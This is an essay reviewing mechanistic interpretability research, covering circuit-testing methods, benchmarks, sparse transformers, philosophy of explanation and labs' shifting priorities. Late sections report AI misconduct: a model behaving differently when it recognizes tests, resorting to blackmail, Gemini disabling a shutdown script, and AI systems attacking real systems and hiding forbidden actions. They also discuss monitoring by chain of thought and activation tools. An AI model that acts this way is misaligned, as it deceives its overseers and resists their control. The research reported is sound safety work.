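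Suppose a model reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. We hypothesize that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and a later component combines the results. Component C and the third number should not matter. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so we should be able to replace A's activation on the first input with its activation on the second. We should also be able to replace B's activation with one from any input whose second number is greater than 3, and C's with one from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements at once, working back from the output, and measures how well the model still performs.

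If A really checks whether the first number is greater than 6, its activations on 5 and 8 differ, and the swap can change the answer. A faithfulness test would keep A in either case, so it would not reveal the mistake. But if the data contain only first numbers below 4 or above 6, the two descriptions always give the same result, and causal scrubbing cannot distinguish them either.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. It hypothesized that two heads check that there are equally many opening and closing brackets and that the sequence starts with an opening one, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. When the hypothesis also specified how the first two heads get their information, it scored 88%, where 100% is the model's normal performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. With details about the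 third head instead, it scored 84%, and with both sets of details, 72%. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps and are harder to satisfy, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the hypothesis specifies.

An incomplete explanation can also pass the test. If a hypothesis ignores heads that make the right answer less likely, scrubbing them can make the rest look better than it is. The method also needs inputs that match exactly on the relevant property, and these may be hard to find, since a dataset may contain only one text with particular names in particular places.

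Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on it, said this is because the method is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad, and Shlegeris thinks the explanations are bad. Another researcher replied that they had used such a test on an explanation of how small models do modular arithmetic, and that the explanation held up well.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

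A circuit can also be tested without a hypothesis about what each component represents. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested two circuits compiled with Tracr and four found by researchers, on three properties:

- **Preservation.** The circuit should do the task as well as the model. They count how often the circuit scores higher than the model, which should be on 40 to 60% of prompts.
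- **Localization.** Removing the circuit should remove all information about the task. The performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the model's.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. They add a random path to the circuit and check whether removing a real edge changes the result more than removing one of the added edges usually does.

The compiled circuits passed all three tests. In small transformers, a circuit for induction passed the localization and minimality tests, and one for Python documentation passed only the minimality test. In GPT-2 small, the indirect-object circuit and the circuit for comparing years failed all three.

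The failures do not mean that these circuits are arbitrary, since the two in GPT-2 were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the circuit for years, without much loss of faithfulness. Some extra edges are unsurprising in the indirect-object circuit, because they used the setup of Conmy and colleagues, who had drawn edges between all heads in linked groups.

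Each test can miss something. A circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass the preservation test, which counts only how often the circuit outscores the full model. The minimality test may treat an edge as unnecessary if another edge can perform the same function. A circuit passes the first two tests if the data do not show a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference.

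They also found that, for the two GPT-2 circuits, replacing all of the model's activations with those from altered prompts did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This strange result did not occur when they replaced activations with zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### Ranking the discovery methods

*MIB* compares discovery methods by plotting faithfulness against circuit size and measuring the area between this curve and 1, so the best score is 0. Random circuits score around 0.7. Refined attribution patching did best overall, scoring between 0.01 and 0.04 on the indirect-object task in four models. Methods that select whole components instead of edges did worse, partly because each selected component adds many edges to the circuit.

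Patching every edge separately measures the effect that attribution patching only estimates, but it doesn't always give better results. This exact method scored 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, but a much worse 0.49 in a small Qwen model. *MIB* also includes one network with a planted indirect-object circuit, where the exact method ranked planted edges above others only 28% of the time, compared with 44% for random scores and 81% for the best form of attribution patching. The exact method may have done badly because it is slow and therefore ran on fewer examples. Another possible reason is that it measures each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges are missing. One planted network isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

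The other comparisons rely on faithfulness, so *MIB* cannot detect when faithfulness favours the wrong circuit. It also replaces excluded activations with those from a matched prompt, which favours some methods. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching scored 0.03 when it used the same replacement and 0.29 when it used averages.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate result. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, but 30 + 47 does not. If we copy only the information about carrying from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best method produced the expected change 65% of the time in its best layer of Llama 3.1. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the plain numbers in the model's activations.

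Other researchers have since submitted methods to the benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well.

### Training with most weights at zero

Planted circuits are known because someone chose the algorithm. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained transformers on Python code without specifying an algorithm, but restricted how the network could carry out the one it learned. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to 0. They gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread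 one concept over many neurons.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform the task with all other nodes fixed at their average values over the training text. A node is a neuron, a single channel in an attention head, or a place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

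One task is to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
3. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron for its keys and the second for its values. Its query is nearly constant, so it attends to the opening mark.
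4. The head adds the second neuron's information to the stream at the last position. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

Suppose the second neuron is 2 at a double mark and −2 at a single one, and the head puts 90% of its attention on the opening mark. The head then carries 1.8 or −1.8 to the last position. The first neuron connects to the head's keys and helps the head find the opening mark, whichever kind it is. The second connects to the values, so it doesn't direct the head's attention, but it supplies the kind of mark needed to close the string.

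The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections have other uses or none. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text, but others did not. Across their tasks, performance stayed high when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average value, but fell severely when only the circuit was removed.

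Gao and colleagues tested a second circuit in a more demanding way. The model uses this circuit to decide whether to close one list or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. The researchers predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close only one list. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite mistake. These predictions are better evidence for the explanation than a high score on the original task, because they concern new inputs and follow from the proposed mechanism.

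### The cost of readable circuits

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicts text equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Part of the difference may come from how they measure size, because they remove only nodes and then count every nonzero edge between the nodes that remain. If ten neurons and ten places in the stream remain, an ordinary weight matrix adds 100 edges to the count, whether or not each one matters, while a sparse matrix adds only the few that are not 0.

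Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Modern chips multiply large blocks of numbers quickly, but run little faster when most of those numbers are scattered zeros. At a fixed size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce models as capable as the best ordinary ones.

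They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing, ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. These results show that the bridges can carry a useful signal, but the ordinary model might still compute that signal differently from the sparse one.

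Even the small circuits fall short of the standard set by causal scrubbing. Gao and colleagues found it much harder to keep performance high when they replaced irrelevant nodes with values from random texts than when they used averages. A test that swaps activations between matched prompts was easier to pass, but it misses whatever the prompts share. In a task where the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, both prompts use the same variable name, so the test missed the components that copy the name.

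Marin-Llobet and Heimer described single weights in sparse models like these, but they could explain a much smaller share of the weights in ordinary models, including Pythia-70m. Following a whole computation would still require combining many of these descriptions.

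## What kind of explanation a circuit is, and whether it is worth the cost

Biologists have long had to combine descriptions of single parts into an account of what the parts do together, which philosophers of science call a mechanistic explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers are looking for this kind of explanation too. The paper defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organized so that together they produce or maintain a phenomenon.

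In the heart, the phenomenon is the circulation of blood, and the entities include chambers, which contract, and valves, which open and close. The organization is that the upper chambers contract before the lower ones and each valve lets blood through in only one direction. A heart with a valve fitted backwards would have the same chambers and valves, but it would not circulate blood properly.

The induction circuit also has this structure. Its entities are two attention heads, and their activities are attending and copying. They are organized so that the previous-token head comes first and supplies part of the other head's keys. In the opposite order, the induction head would run before the information it needs for matching was available. In the dog-head circuit, a list of the left-facing and right-facing detectors would omit the inhibition between them.

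### Functional organization

*Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) compares this kind of explanation with the usual tools of explainable AI, each of which answers one narrow question. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's decision to show which parts of the input mattered for it. Kästner and Crook accept that this is often enough. But they argue that no collection of such answers shows how the system will respond to something new, and that testing can't show this either because there are too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens.

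Kästner and Crook recommend that researchers borrow the methods of the life sciences. Decomposition divides a capability into simpler functions, localization assigns each function to a part of the system, and recomposition puts the parts back together to see if they work. The hand-written curve detectors are an example of recomposition. Kästner and Crook admit that this approach takes far more time and labour than applying a ready-made tool.

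One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this, but researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand. This is a good argument for looking inside the model but a weaker one for circuits, because the explanation relies on what single neurons respond to. To predict when the label will determine the answer, someone would also need to know how strongly the label and the apple each affect it.

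### Right answers by the wrong steps

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from the puzzle that researchers do not understand a neural network even though they know every weight, can measure every activation exactly and can repeat any experiment. They do not know the algorithm, meaning the steps the network follows and what its intermediate results represent.

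Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must concern the trained network itself rather than the wider system around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace the causal steps from input to output, and be possible to refute by experiment. The label "curve detector" can meet all of these conditions except the third, because it doesn't trace any causal steps.

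They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which compares outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which compares the intermediate steps. If an explanation predicts the values s₁, s₂, … at successive layers, and the model's activations are x₁, x₂, …, then each s should closely match the corresponding x. Explaining the counting network for exclusive-or with the difference network would be behaviourally faithful, because their outputs match, but wrong about the steps. On the input (1,1), both networks output 0, but the explanation gives hidden values of 0 and 0, while the real ones are 2 and 1.

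A complete copy of the network would match it at every layer but wouldn't help anyone understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also expect an explanation to compress what it describes in a way that people can use. Compression alone is not enough, because a zip file is no easier to understand than the data it compresses.

### Who decides what the parts are

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can recover more or less accurately. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists treat the firing of a neuron as a simple activity when they study a brain circuit, and as a phenomenon to explain when they study ion channels. Neither level is more real than the other, and the choice between them depends on the researcher's purpose. Similarly, the best division of a network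 for controlling its output may not be the best for detecting deception.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A network's activations and the effects of changing them don't depend on anyone's purposes, so a claim about a circuit can be false at any level of detail. But no experiment on GPT-2 can show that attention heads, rather than neurons, are the true nodes of the indirect-object circuit, because choosing between them requires an assumption about what the explanation is for.

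Williams and colleagues also find the word "feature" ambiguous. It can mean something in the network, such as a neuron or a direction, which philosophers call the vehicle, or the property of the input that the vehicle represents, which they call the content. The dispute over 4e:55 is partly about content (whether the neuron represents V shapes or cats and cars) and partly about vehicles (whether researchers should study neurons or learned directions). Cammarata could be right about only one of these questions.

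### What happened in neuroscience

Neuroscience went through a similar change. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular orientations. In 1972 Horace Barlow argued that perception depends on the activity of a fairly small number of highly selective neurons, so finding out what each neuron responds to would explain much of it.

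Other results suggested that single neurons were too small a unit. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys as they reached for targets. Each neuron was active for a wide range of directions, but a sum over many neurons predicted the movement well:

direction ≈ sum of (activity above baseline × preferred direction)

If a neuron that prefers "right" and one that prefers "up" are equally active, the sum of their preferred directions, weighted by activity, points diagonally, which neither neuron prefers. A feature that lies along a direction in a layer is the same idea. Combining neurons this way better describes what they represent, but it does not explain how their connections produce the movement.

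In 1986 researchers published the wiring of a small worm, *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but they still cannot predict most of the worm's behaviour from the diagram. This is partly because the diagram does not give the strength of each connection, and partly because chemical signals can change what the same wiring does. People who study artificial networks have the advantage of knowing the exact weights, although attention also changes the effective connections from one text to the next.

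Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor, whose workings engineers already understand. They simulated the chip running three early video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they carry out general operations that the game happened to need, so it would be wrong to call one of them the "Donkey Kong transistor". An automatically discovered circuit can be misread in the same way, because it lists the parts that matter for a task but not the operation each part performs.

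Other critics in neuroscience argue that researchers need to study behaviour carefully before they can recognize its mechanism. Williams and colleagues agree, and recommend looking for unusual errors that one algorithm would make and another would not, as the test with two repeated names in GPT-2 did. They also mention philosophers who think a causal explanation need not describe a mechanism. It may be enough that changing one variable reliably changes the outcome. Much of the case for steering models without tracing their circuits depends on a similar view.

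### Whether large networks have a readable mechanism

Some critics believe that large networks have no mechanism that people could understand, which would make circuits the wrong kind of explanation. Others think only that finding the mechanism takes too much effort. An argument for one claim may not support the other.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a large model is a complex system, with countless weak connections between huge numbers of parts, and that scientists usually study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists, for example, do not follow individual molecules. People often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences were involved, and the same may be true of a model's decisions.

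The essay also argues that an advanced model is probably too large to compress into an explanation a person can hold in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while the explanation may have to fit in a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the compression would be more than a billion to one. If that were possible, the model would hardly need to be so large. Compression also tends to lose rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

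The weather is a less helpful example than it seems, because forecasters also use a mechanism, but one with larger parts. They divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how pressure, temperature and wind in each cell affect the others. Williams and colleagues answer the charge that circuits are reductionist in a similar way, arguing that a mechanism can have parts at any level.

But temperature is a useful summary because the molecules in a gas are similar enough to average, which isn't true of a neuron for Colorado and one for the *Titanic*. Researchers also do not know which larger parts of a language model would allow a simple description of its behaviour. The essay suggests representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. This gives some control over a model, but it doesn't explain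 how the model produces or uses those patterns.

The argument from size is strongest against a short explanation of everything a model does. A circuit for closing quotation marks has to explain only one behaviour, and people can understand a large system piece by piece without keeping all of it in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a network can handle new inputs only if it has learned some regularities, so there must be some structure to describe. They assume, without claiming to have shown, that people can understand this structure. They call this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

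Cammarata offers evidence for optimism about neurons, but calls the essay a working hypothesis. Olah has been more cautious. Hyperdimensional quotes an earlier remark that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

I find no equally good reply to the point about rare cases.

Researchers have used circuits to predict some unusual failures, such as the mistakes on very long nested lists, but those failures followed from the part of the mechanism they had already found. A model may handle a rare case with components outside the circuit, and a good average score may not reveal this, so a circuit can't rule out other failures.

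The essay's last argument is that the field's returns so far are "roughly nonexistent". But most of its examples are not circuits. Feature visualization and the misleading results from BERT concern single units, and saliency maps highlight parts of the input. The clearest example of a circuit is from a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. The study took months, and the components it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The essay does not discuss Anthropic's attribution graphs, which had appeared a few weeks earlier. It also observes that models often keep working when someone removes whole layers, and concludes that the organization of components matters more than the components alone, which is a reason to prefer circuits to labels for single units.

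### Google DeepMind's test of usefulness

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, is mainly about whether this kind of work is worth the effort. Its eight authors include Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who led the work on ACDC. They say their team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely, because progress had disappointed them and most existing methods struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools. The obstacles they list include errors in learned features and the way models compensate for ablated parts.

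The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. In retrospect, they could not say how much a lower error mattered. They learned more from concrete tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on sparse features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. They now recommend choosing a "proxy task" (an objective test on today's models that stands in for a problem expected in future ones) and trying the simplest methods first.

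In their leading example, Anthropic found before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found this direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

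In another case, Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and found confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. When they specified in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so explaining the behavior did not require a circuit.

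These cases show that partial understanding can be enough, but neither includes a comparison between a circuit and a simpler method on the same problem. Google DeepMind calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not rule out that it could work. It recommends using attribution-graph tools routinely where they are already available.

A proxy task can also test understanding. For instance, researchers might have to predict what an intervention will do. The swap from Texas to California would count as such a test, but a high faithfulness score alone would not. The team also wants stronger reasons for studying GPT-2 small or toy networks, whose quirks may not carry over to current models. These points are a serious challenge to much of the evidence for circuits.

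In the Sonnet example, several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not make it resort to blackmail. Finding out what each direction feeds into might explain the difference. Goel and colleagues tried this on features with similar labels, and it helped only modestly.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had a more ambitious goal. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the goal as something like a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track.

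In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

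Lindsey's first reason is that Anthropic needs interpretability now to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. The team also worries that models' outputs and written reasoning will become less informative as models do more of their work internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Finally, AI systems including Claude have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to these actions.

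According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses tools that do this as a basis for monitoring models in production, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do this. They make two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation x from the residual stream into a written description, and the other tries to recover the activation from the description alone:

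x → description → x′

Training brings x′ closer to x, so the description has to preserve information about the activation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without its output mentioning this. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with other methods.

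Such a description resembles a label for a whole activation rather than for a single unit. It can indicate that the model represents a situation as a test, but not which components produced that representation or whether it affected the answer. An investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a real system still needs causal evidence. A simple intervention might provide it, or a circuit for that one decision, which takes much less work than a complete account of the model.

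Lindsey's reasons concern what Anthropic needs soon and what it can achieve in that time. They don't imply that circuits are the wrong explanation. The concern about written reasoning even strengthens the case for looking inside models, because the method that worked on Gemini depends on the model writing down what matters.

Circuit research may also come to need less human labour. People spent months studying ten curve detectors, and Cammarata now proposes using AI agents to run experiments on neurons and circuits at scale. Google DeepMind already counts investigations by agents among the field's successes. Automating this work would make it easier to label parts and test proposed mechanisms, but some problems, such as finding the smallest circuit, would still be intractable.
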